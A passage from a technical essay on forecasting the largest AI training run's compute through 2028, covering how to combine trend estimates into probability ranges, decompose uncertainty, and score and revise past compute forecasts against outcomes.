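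The weighted average of the logarithms gives 3.3×/year, or about 11-fold growth over the two years. Equal weights give 3.0×/year, or 9-fold growth. Averaging the judged weights with equal ones gives 3.1×/year, and leaving out the data-centre estimate gives 3.5×/year, or 12-fold growth.

The correction for run length matters more than any of these changes. Without it, the trend goes back to 4.6× and the combined rate rises to 3.7×/year, or 14-fold growth over two years. Epoch AI's interval for when runs stop getting longer extends to September 2029, so the higher figure is quite possible.

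## Turning weighted estimates into a probability range

A growth rate of 3.3×/year is a central estimate. Anyone planning a power plant or a legal threshold around it also needs to know how far off it could be. Four things can push the forecast away from the truth:

- error within each estimate, because analysts fit every trend to a limited sample
- disagreement between estimates, which usually exceeds their sampling errors
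- the starting level, since labs rarely disclose the compute of their largest runs
- future changes, from a single slow year to a lasting break in the trend

In logarithms these errors add. If L is the log of today's largest run and g the growth rate in OOM/year, then after h years

log₁₀ C = L + g · h + later shocks and breaks

and, when the errors are independent,

variance = σ_L² + (σ_w² + σ_b²) · h² + k² · h + variance from breaks

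Here σ_L is the error in the starting level, σ_w is the error within an estimate, σ_b is the spread between estimates, and k is the size of a typical yearly shock.

### How the error grows with time

An error in the starting estimate stays the same size at every horizon. An error in the growth rate adds up each year, so a rate that is 0.1 OOM/year too high makes the forecast 0.1 OOM too high after one year and 0.5 OOM too high after five. Independent yearly shocks partly cancel. If the typical shock is 0.2 OOM, the typical deviation from trend after five years is 0.2 × √5 ≈ 0.45 OOM, compared with 1 OOM if all five shocks went in the same direction.

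Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this kind of formula on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They treated the log of each cost as a random walk with drift, which moves by a constant amount plus a random shock each year. If a forecaster estimates the drift and the size of the shocks from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error after τ years, in units of the estimated shock variance, is

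(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m comes from error in the estimated rate. The two are equal when the horizon is as long as the history. With five years of history, shocks contribute five times as much as rate error to a one-year forecast, but only a quarter as much to a twenty-year one. The factor in front, which is 2 for m = 5, accounts for having to estimate the size of the shocks as well.

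Farmer and Lafond then made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at each date and looking up to 20 years ahead. Once they allowed for some correlation between successive shocks, the errors grew roughly as the theory predicts. Some of the technologies had trend breaks, which the model does not account for, but these were not common or large enough to ruin the forecasts.

A random walk forecast also starts from the latest value instead of from a fitted trend line, so if that value is low, the shortfall is treated as permanent rather than as a temporary dip. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest value was more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

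### Averaging rates, quantiles or probabilities

Suppose one trend estimate is 3×/year and another is 6×/year, each with a standard error of 0.05 OOM/year, and we want to forecast total growth over four years. There are three common ways to combine the two estimates.

1. Average the rates. The mean of the logarithms is 4.2×/year. If both trends are independent measurements of one true rate, averaging also shrinks the standard error to 0.035.
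2. Average the quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. The forecaster averages the two 5th percentiles, then the two medians, and so on.
3. Average the probabilities. This is the linear pool. With equal weights, it gives each trend a 50% chance of being the right one.

| Method | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged rates | 190-fold | 324-fold | 550-fold |
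| Averaged quantiles | 150-fold | 324-fold | 690-fold |
| Linear pool | 45-fold | 324-fold | 2,300-fold |

The medians match, but the pool has two peaks, at 81-fold and 1,296-fold growth. Its median lies between them, where the probability density is about a fiftieth of that at either peak. If one of the two trends is right, the "90%" interval from averaging the rates has about a 3% chance of containing the outcome. Averaging the quantiles instead raises that chance only to 9%.

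The pool is wider because its variance has two parts:

pool variance = average of the variances + variance of the means

Averaging the quantiles of normal distributions leaves out the spread between their means. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan warn that averaging the endpoints of several intervals, a common shortcut, can understate the uncertainty for the same reason, most obviously when the intervals don't overlap.

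A wider range isn't always better, though. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) compared the two methods on professional forecasts of US growth and inflation. Averaging quantiles did better, even where the pool was already too narrow. A theoretical objection, according to *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023), is that pooling forecasts that are each well calibrated gives a combined forecast that is too wide.

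Evidence from expert judgement supports the other side. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* covers 49 studies in which experts gave ranges for uncertain quantities. In 28 studies, a statistical test at the 5% level would reject the averaged quantiles as inaccurate. *Angular Combining* recommends testing both methods on past data for each application, and proposes a compromise between them. Nobody has a large enough set of past forecasts to run that test for compute in 2028.

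Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend averaging the quantiles when forecasts differ only by something like sampling noise, because the noise should cancel, and using the pool when they represent different possible futures. They tested both methods on simulated epidemics. When the models disagreed about whether immunity fades, the pool scored better on 84% of simulated outcomes for total cases, because averaging quantiles had put a peak between the two real possibilities. For the height of the first wave, which hardly depends on fading immunity, averaging quantiles scored better 54% of the time. That rose to 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. They simulated the outcomes from the same family of models, so results for real epidemics would be less clear-cut.

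By this rule, two fits that use the same language models but different starting dates should be averaged first. Chip sales and frontier training runs are different quantities, so their weights work as probabilities and their estimates should be pooled. The extra width from pooling is less of a worry here than in theory, because the published intervals cover only sampling error and are already too narrow.

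### The largest training run at the end of 2028

The target is the training compute, including post-training, of the largest run behind any model published by 31 December 2028. The forecast starts at the end of 2026, so h = 2.

**Growth rates and weights.** Four series from late 2026 go into the pool.

| Series | Growth per year | OOM/year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 5× | 0.70 | 0.4 |
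| Lab spending × performance per dollar | 5.2× | 0.72 | 0.2 |
| Largest data centre | 3.3× | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| Chips sold | 2.5× | 0.40 | 0.2 |

Training compute gets the most weight because it is the quantity being forecast, but no more than half the total because so few of its data come from after mid-2025.

The second series uses spending growth of 3.5×/year, midway between OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of training runs grows 3.5×/year. Multiplying by the 1.49×/year gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2×/year. The spending data are recent, but they cover everything the labs do, and rental prices can rise.

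The data-centre series is also current, but a lab can spread one run over several sites. Chip sales are a poor guide to the size of any single run, but they still get a weight of 0.2 because the labs' compute may stop growing faster than the industry's before 2029.

The weighted mean is 0.61 OOM/year, or 4.1×. The spread between series is

σ_b = √(0.4 × 0.09² + 0.2 × 0.11² + 0.2 × 0.09² + 0.2 × 0.21²) ≈ 0.13 OOM/year

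Epoch AI's interval of 4× to 6× for training compute implies a within-series standard error of 0.05. The spending series is probably less certain, so the forecast uses 0.06 for all four series.

**Starting level.** The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The trend line through the ten record-setting models from GPT-3 to Grok 4 reaches 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026.

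The largest run must be at least as large as GPT-6 Astra's, and another lab may have trained something bigger without disclosing it. A median of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with a standard error of 0.25 orders of magnitude seems reasonable. The 90% interval runs from 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just above Grok 4's compute, to 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a little below the trend line.

**Yearly shocks.** The record rose by 0.81 OOM in 2021, 0.13 in 2022, 1.27 in 2023, 0 in 2024, 1.00 in 2025 and, using the assumed starting level, 0.48 in 2026. These changes have a standard deviation of 0.50. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. Their fitted line gives 0.47 for something growing 4×/year, though this extrapolates well beyond the fastest technology in their data.

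However, 0.5 is too high because the yearly changes alternate. A big jump tends to come before a quiet year, so much of the noise comes from the timing of releases. Over two-year periods, the record rose by 0.94, 1.27 and 1.48 OOM, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Independent yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.5 would have produced 0.71. A two-year figure of 0.27 implies k = 0.19, rounded to 0.2 for the forecast. This estimate is one of the less certain inputs because it relies on only three changes.

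**Trend breaks.** The forecast gives a 35% chance that growth slows by 0.2 OOM/year from mid-2027, which would lower the result for the end of 2028 by 0.3 OOM. It gives a 10% chance that growth speeds up by the same amount and a 55% chance of neither. The frontier slowdown around 2018 was similar in size (0.18 OOM/year).

Growth is more likely to slow than to speed up because training runs will probably stop getting longer during the period. Construction plans also imply that the largest data centre will grow more slowly than its past trend. The last two series already exclude growth in run length, so the chance of slowing isn't higher still. Growth could speed up if the labs' revenue keeps growing faster than their compute bills.

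**Running the forecast.** A simulation needs only a few steps:

1. Pick one of the four series at random, using the weights as probabilities.
2. Draw a growth rate around that series' central estimate.
3. Draw a starting level, a shock for each year and one of the three break outcomes.
4. Add them up, then repeat many thousands of times and sort the results.

The program must use one series for the whole of each simulated future. If it picks a new one each year, the lasting disagreement between series becomes yearly noise, and its contribution after five years falls from 0.63 OOM to 0.28.

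Because all the errors here are normal, the twelve combinations of series and break can also be added up exactly. The result is:

- 5th percentile: 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP
- 50th percentile: 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP
- 95th percentile: 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The median is 14 times the starting level, compared with 11 times if growth were 3.3×/year. The chance of a run above 10²⁸ FLOP is 73%, and the chance of one above 10²⁹ FLOP is 9%. Averaging the four rates and reporting only their sampling error would have given a range of 1.6 to 3.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is far too narrow.

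### Where the width comes from

The table breaks the uncertainty down by source and applies the same assumptions to other horizons. Entries are standard deviations in OOM, except in the last row.

| Source | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each series | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Between series | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Starting level | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Yearly shocks | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
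| Trend break in mid-2027 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| Approximate 90% range, either side | 3.8× | 6.8× | 50× |

For a one-year forecast, the most useful thing to research is the size of today's largest training run. In a five-year forecast, that size hardly matters, and most of the uncertainty is about which series to follow and whether the trend will break. The sampling error that analysts publish is among the smallest sources of uncertainty at every horizon.

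The choice between pooling and averaging quantiles matters less at two years than the 3× and 6× example suggests. Averaging quantiles would give 4 × 10²⁷ to 1.1 × 10²⁹, a 28-fold range, compared with 46-fold for pooling. The pooled distribution has only one peak because the other errors fill the gaps between the series. A single peak is probably right, since chip supply could partly hold back the labs, and they would then grow at some rate in between.

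### Other weights, and a check against buildings

The two alternatives below represent a forecaster who mostly trusts the past trend and one who expects supply to determine how fast compute grows. The weights are listed in the same order as the series above, and the growth rate excludes any break.

| Weights | Growth per year | 5th | 50th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 4.1× | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
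| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4.5× | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁹ |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 3.2× | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 8.8 × 10²⁸ |

These different weights change the median by only a factor of two. Equal weights give a median of 1.9 × 10²⁸. Replacing the 2.5×/year estimate for chip sales with the older estimate of 3.3×/year would raise the median by about 10%.

The starting level matters more. Starting from the trend line's value of 5 × 10²⁷ would multiply every percentile by 3.3, raising the median to 7 × 10²⁸.

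Planned buildings help to show which of these numbers are believable. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per H100 and 40% utilisation, running the whole site for 8.6 months, about the longest sensible run, gives

3.7 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.25 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The training run in the median forecast could therefore run on one site that a company already plans to build. The 95th percentile would take about four Hyperions, or two if the lab trained in a faster 8-bit format. Getting that much compute would be hard, but Epoch AI's data include another site of 3.5 million H100-equivalents due in November 2027 and two of 2 million due by January 2028. Starting from the trend line would put the 95th percentile at about 4.6 × 10²⁹, or fourteen Hyperions, which is a good reason to start from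 the lower level. The check also suggests that the top of the main forecast's range is slightly too high.

### Reporting the forecast

Farmer and Lafond give a good model of how to state a result. Drawing on experience with many technologies, they put the chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%. The sentence has a date, a quantity, a probability and a reason. A report on the compute forecast needs a little more:

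We expect the largest training run behind any model published by the end of 2028 to use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP (our median), with a 90% range of 3 × 10²⁷ to 1.4 × 10²⁹. We gave 40% of the weight to the past trend in training compute, because it directly measures the quantity we are forecasting, and 20% each to estimates based on lab spending, the largest data centre and chip sales. We assumed a 35% chance of a slowdown and a 10% chance of a speed-up from mid-2027. Other weights move the median to between 1.3 and 2.6 × 10²⁸. Starting from the long-run trend line instead of our estimate of today's largest run would more than triple the median.

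Two significant figures are plenty. The full inputs belong in a table or a spreadsheet so that readers can change them.

The report should also say how the forecast will be judged. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks about a run of at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, and its rules are a useful template. The model's publication date decides whether it counts, a developer's statement overrides Epoch AI's estimate, and Epoch AI's confidence labels don't matter. Such rules are important when a model such as GPT-6 Astra is "nearly" at the threshold.

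If Epoch AI's published estimate settles the question, the forecaster is predicting that estimate, including its error. Even for a model with the best confidence label, the error is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which would widen the two-year range from a factor of 6.8 in either direction to a factor of about 9.

The range includes no separate allowance for a war over Taiwan, an international pause or a financial crash, any of which could slow growth by much more than 0.2 OOM/year. It also leaves out any error that runs through Epoch AI's databases, because all four series come from Epoch AI and the error would not appear as disagreement between them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found shared errors when it compared two ways of forecasting technology costs, one based on time and the other on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both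 missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

### Projection or prediction

Howerton and colleagues distinguish a forecast of what will happen from a scenario projection of what would happen under stated assumptions. Leaving the break out of the compute forecast turns it into a projection. Its median is 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP if the weighted mix of trends continues unbroken. The 2.1 × 10²⁸ figure is an attempt at an all-things-considered prediction, so the forecaster must also judge how likely the assumptions are.

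Readers often confuse scenario ranges with probability intervals. In its 2025 study of how many models will exceed compute thresholds, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 if trends continued, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The 80% interval around each projection covers uncertainty in chip prices, run length and how compute is spread across models, but not in investment or the number of models, which differ between the scenarios.

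A reader who assumes the band around the middle line has an 80% chance of containing the actual value will therefore be overconfident. Epoch AI calls the outer scenarios "plausible extremes" but gives no probabilities for them. To make a prediction from the three scenarios, a forecaster would have to supply those probabilities and pool the scenarios, as with the growth rates above.

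## Checking forecasts against outcomes and revising them

Forecasters can't check a forecast for 2028 yet, but they can test its method on past data. In this kind of test, called a retrodiction, they pick an earlier date, use the method to predict what came next, and compare the prediction with what happened. The test is fair only if the model was built without information from after that date. Most published tests of compute forecasts break this rule in some way.

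### Starting from GPT-3

In 2024 Epoch AI checked whether growth of 4–5×/year from GPT-3, released in May 2020, would have predicted the training compute of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The table shows the same calculation with the addition of Grok 4, which came out a year after the study. Using only data up to June 2020, Epoch AI found growth rates of 3.2×/year for notable models and 6.9×/year for frontier models. The table also uses their geometric mean, 4.7×/year.

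| Growth per year | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2× | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 4× | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 4.7× | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 5× | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 6.9× | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 6.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Estimated actual | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

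GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both fall between the 4× and 5× rows. This is weak evidence for the 4–5×/year figure, because both models were in the data that produced it. A forecaster in June 2020 would have had to choose between growth rates of roughly 3× and 7× a year, which give forecasts for GPT-4 that differ almost ninefold.

Averaging the two rates with equal weights would have worked well, overshooting GPT-4 by 12%, Gemini 1.0 Ultra by 44% and Grok 4 by about 70%. Some of this accuracy is luck, since one rate happened to be too low and the other too high.

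Grok 4 is a fairer test of 4–5×/year because it was released after Epoch AI's data ended, and its compute also falls between the two rows. The trend has fit less well since then. Growth of 4×/year from GPT-3 reaches 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, about twice the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra.

Choosing GPT-3 as the starting point also benefits from hindsight. Growth of 4×/year from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 gives 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by March 2023, 18 times GPT-4's estimated compute.

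### Testing model counts

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* tested its simulation against model counts from 2020 to 2023. All 12 counts of models above fixed compute thresholds, and all 12 counts of models close to the largest one, fell within the simulation's 90% ranges. For example, 54 notable models had passed 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2023, and the simulation's range was 36 to 128.

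However, the simulation was fitted to data from 2017 to 2023, which included every year in the test. Four of the 12 threshold counts were also zeros that the simulation could hardly have missed. With 24 independent 90% ranges, we would expect two or three misses, and the chance of none is only 8%. The ranges may therefore have been too wide for the years used for fitting, although this calculation is only approximate because the counts overlap.

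The test and the forecast also used different assumptions about the largest model's share of each year's training compute. In the test, that share was equally likely to be anything from 5% to 50%, with a median of 28%. For 2025 onwards, Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scale, so they switched to a distribution with a median of 16%, which the test didn't check.

The result for 2024 is more convincing because the fit excluded that year. The simulation gave 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year, with a range of 18 to 27, and Epoch AI had found 24. But the simulation still used the estimated size of that year's largest model instead of predicting it.

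Epoch AI tested its 2025 model of these counts on years it hadn't used to fit the model. With data up to 2022, its predictions of the number of new AI models above four thresholds in 2024 had an average error of 5. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. These are proper tests, but an error of 5 is hard to judge without the actual count, since it would be large for a count of 6 and small for a count of 40. Epoch AI also extrapolated training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment, so the tests don't support its investment scenarios.

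Separating the years still leaves some hindsight if the forecaster uses today's database, because analysts keep adding older models and revising their compute estimates. Epoch AI found that the apparent recent fall in the number of notable models began earlier in a year-old copy of its data, which suggests that later additions had filled part of the gap. To find out what someone could have predicted in 2022, a forecaster should use a copy of the database saved that year.

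### The 2022 projection of the largest run

In 2022 Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use a median of about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is six times the median and well above the range.

The score depends on which date "2025" refers to, though. Epoch AI's formulas count years from 2022, and its dates for passing later milestones are consistent with each row of the table referring to 1 January. On 1 January 2025 the largest known model was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The next table interpolates between the projection's figures for 2025 and 2030.

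| Date | Projected median | Projected range | Largest known or reported run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | 7.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ – 1.4 × 10²⁶ | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| February 2025 | 9.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ – 1.7 × 10²⁶ | Grok 3, 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| July 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ – 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 January 2026 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ – 6.4 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
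| December 2026 | 9.2 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ – 2.6 × 10²⁷ | GPT-6 Astra, just under 10²⁷ |

On this reading, the projection was about right at the start of 2025, too low for most of that year, and about right again by the end of 2026.

The starting level was slightly low. Dividing the 2025 median by three years of growth at 4×/year gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of 2022, while Epoch AI's later list gives 2.0 × 10²⁴ for FLAN 137B, the largest model at that time. This difference accounts for a factor of 1.6.

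The forecast growth rate was very accurate. The record for training compute rose 250-fold, or 4.0×/year, from FLAN 137B at the start of 2022 to Grok 4 at the end of 2025.

The forecast's main fault was that its range was too narrow. Epoch AI varied the growth rates and the date when growth would slow, but every simulated path started from the same level and followed a smooth curve. Actual records rise in jumps, and Grok 3 alone raised this one sevenfold. Adding yearly shocks of 0.2 OOM, the size used in the 2028 forecast, would have raised the top of the range for July 2025 from 3 × 10²⁶ to about 10²⁷ FLOP, enough to include Grok 4.

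Measurement error could also explain the miss, since the lower estimates of Grok 4's compute that Transformer reports would be comfortably inside the range.

### Counts above the legal thresholds

The first dates in two 2025 forecasts of model counts have now arrived. The April column gives the medians and 90% ranges from Kumar and Manning. The May column gives Epoch AI's median scenario, with its conservative and aggressive scenarios in brackets where it published them. Epoch AI's figures are for the following 1 January.

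| Threshold and date | April 2025 forecast | May 2025 projection | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵, end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | | 33 by mid-2025, 22 more possible |
| 10²⁶, end of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | about 10 | at least 2 |
| 10²⁵, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | | no current count |
| 10²⁶, end of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) | no current count |
| 10²⁷, end of 2026 | 2 (0–5) | | GPT-6 Astra just below |

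The forecast of 45 models above 10²⁵ FLOP was probably close. Epoch AI's public tally had 24 such models at the end of 2024 and 33 in mid-2025, and at that pace it would have reached a little over 40 by December. But in November 2026 the tally's newest entries still dated from about mid-2025, so nobody can use it to confirm this.

The 10²⁶ forecast is almost impossible to score because some developers don't disclose how much compute they used. Only Grok 3 and Grok 4 clearly passed the threshold. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 may have passed it, and eight more models on the tally have no compute figure. The count by July 2025 was therefore between 2 and 12, so a forecast of 3 to 11 can hardly be shown to be wrong.

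Epoch AI's median forecast of 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026 looks high, but releases from the second half of 2025 could have brought the count to 10. Its aggressive scenario, which it set to agree with an earlier staff forecast whose 90th percentile was 25 such models by 2026, is harder to believe. Reaching 25 would have required almost every leading lab to pass the threshold repeatedly without saying so, and Anthropic has indicated that most of its frontier models stayed below it.

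The medians of 24 and 30 for the end of 2026 are similar, but both studies extrapolated from the same database, so they could easily share the same errors.

When developers disclose this little about their models' compute, a forecaster should score the forecast against two counts: the models with a published estimate above the threshold, and those models plus any others that might be above it. The forecast has clearly failed only if both counts are above the forecast range or both are below it.

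### AI 2027 and the world's chips

Dean's supply forecast for *AI 2027* was that world AI compute would grow 2.25× per year from early 2025 to the end of 2027. The measured column uses the compute stock reconstructed earlier from Epoch AI's figures, and its last entry assumes that 2026 sales were 2.5 times 2025 sales.

| End of year | Forecast stock (million H100-equivalents) | Measured stock (million) |
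|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | 53 |

The forecast for the end of 2025 was only 10% low, partly by luck, because two errors nearly cancelled. Dean started about a quarter too high, then forecast that the stock would grow 2.1× during 2025, when it actually grew about 3×. The growth error should leave the forecast about 25% too low by the end of 2026.

Dean's figures for OpenAI have the same pattern. The figure for the end of 2024 is 460,000 H100-equivalents, above Epoch AI's estimate of 386,000. At the forecast growth of 3.4×/year, it becomes 1.56 million a year later, below Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million.

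The size of the error in world compute is uncertain. Epoch AI gives most of its chip estimates an interval of about 1.5× in either direction, and *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at "more than 15 million" in January 2026. It is more certain that Dean's growth figure of 2.25× was too low, because Epoch AI also found that compute capacity grew 2.6× in the year to late 2026. Dean's figure is much closer to the 2.3× per year that Epoch AI once estimated for Nvidia's chips since 2019, a period that began well before the boom.

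AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, by "pace of progress", where 1 means that events are keeping to the scenario's schedule. The overall score for quantitative measures was about 0.65, but compute growth was mostly on pace. The largest training run may have been an exception. The graders' best guess was that no leading company had used substantially more training compute than GPT-4.5 required, though they stressed that they were extremely uncertain because of company secrecy.

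A forecast's pace score depends on whether the grader compares levels or growth. World compute reached 20 million H100-equivalents about seven weeks earlier than on Dean's path, which gives a pace of 1.1. But world compute tripled in one year, while on Dean's path tripling took about 1.4 years, which gives a pace of 1.4. Scoring both would show that the path started too high and grew too slowly, two errors that partly cancel when only the level is scored.

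### How large a miss should change the weights

A miss matters only relative to the error the forecaster expected, including error in measuring the outcome. If several series went into the forecast, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−(y − fᵢ)² / 2s²)

Here y is the observed growth in orders of magnitude, fᵢ is the growth predicted from series i, and s is the typical error from everything except the choice of series.

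Suppose the forecast is for the largest run of 2028, and the record only doubles in 2027 instead of growing 4.1×. The starting level contributes 0.25 OOM of error, a year's shocks 0.20, sampling error 0.06 and the estimate of the new record about 0.3. Combined in quadrature, these give an s of 0.44. The last column shows the weights if the record doubles again in 2028, when s is 0.50.

| Series | Weight now | After one slow year | After two |
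|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 40% | 35% | 23% |
| Lab spending × performance per dollar | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| Largest data centre | 20% | 23% | 28% |
| Chips sold | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| Combined growth per year | 4.1× | 3.9× | 3.4× |

One year at half the expected growth barely changes the forecast. Two such years justify a real revision.

As a rough guide, a miss smaller than s doesn't justify changing the weights, and for a miss between s and 2s the formula is enough to adjust them. If the outcome is more than 2s from every series, reweighting can't fix the forecast, because all the series were wrong in the same way or the range left something out. The 2022 projection needed a wider range more than a different growth rate.

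A forecaster needs several forecasts to judge whether their ranges are wide enough. With ten independent 90% ranges, one miss is normal. Three or more misses would happen only 7% of the time if the ranges were right, so a forecaster who sees that many should widen them.

### A break or a lull

Growth in the compute used for the largest training run may be in a lull. The record roughly doubled from Grok 4 in July 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, whereas growth of 5×/year would have raised it nearly sevenfold, a shortfall of about 0.5 orders of magnitude. Ordinary shocks and uncertainty about both models' compute together produce a typical error nearly that large, so the shortfall could easily be chance. A similar lull happened before, when Gemini 1.0 Ultra held the record for 14 months until Grok 3 beat it by a factor of seven.

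When revising a forecast after a slowdown, knowing the cause helps more than knowing the size. Epoch AI treated GPT-5's smaller training run as a temporary dip and expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. If the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, that prediction was correct, and a forecaster who had treated GPT-5 as the start of a permanent decline would have been wrong.

Forecasters should revise sooner when a slowdown comes from a limit that someone identified beforehand. If growth slows in 2027, they should check whether training runs have stopped getting longer, since Epoch AI expected run length to reach its useful limit around then. A slowdown with that cause would probably last unless labs added chips faster.

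The product cycle makes chip sales hard to check against a forecast. Epoch AI notes that sales have sometimes shrunk when a new generation arrives, so even a quarterly decline doesn't prove that the trend has broken. Comparing the same point in successive cycles is safer. Nvidia's sales rose 5.8-fold, or 3.2× per year, between the H100 jump in the second quarter of 2023 and the Blackwell jump in the fourth quarter of 2024.

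The forecaster can use this to write down a test before the Rubin figures arrive. Suppose the Rubin jump comes in the first quarter of 2027. Growth of 2.5×/year since the Blackwell jump would put Nvidia's sales that quarter at about 9.7 million H100-equivalents, and growth of 2×/year would put them at 5.9 million. A result near the lower figure would suggest a break in the trend, unless Google's and Amazon's chips had taken market share from Nvidia.

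In the meantime, data centre capacity can serve as another check. The capacity of the largest data centre in Epoch AI's records rose from 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 1.5 million by November 2026, still doubling about every seven months. This is only weak evidence for a lull, because new chips take months to install and a fall in sales would show up late in this series.

### Not chasing the latest point

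The most recent growth rate is nearly always the noisiest. The step from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra implies growth of 1.8×/year, but adding GPT-6 Astra to the ten record-setting models from GPT-3 to Grok 4 lowers the fitted rate only from 4.8× to 4.3×/year, a change within one standard error. A forecaster who switched to 1.8× would discard six years of data because of one model whose compute is known only from a news report.

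A few habits make this mistake less likely:

1. Set review dates in advance, perhaps once a year, instead of revising after each big release.
2. Refit with and without the newest model, and leave out the last few months of any series that fills in late.
3. Keep revisions to the data separate from changes in the world. Epoch AI cut its estimate for Grok 3 by about a quarter, which changed the trend without anything having happened.
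4. Keep the old forecasts and their data public, so that others can score them.
5. Decide beforehand which input each result would change.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative question on a run of at least 10²⁷ FLOP, which closes in June 2027, is a good case for applying the last of these. The 2028 forecast gives about a 76% chance that such a run will exist by the end of 2026. If the question closes without one, the forecaster should first lower the starting level, which would reduce the forecast for 2028 even if growth stayed at 4.1×/year.
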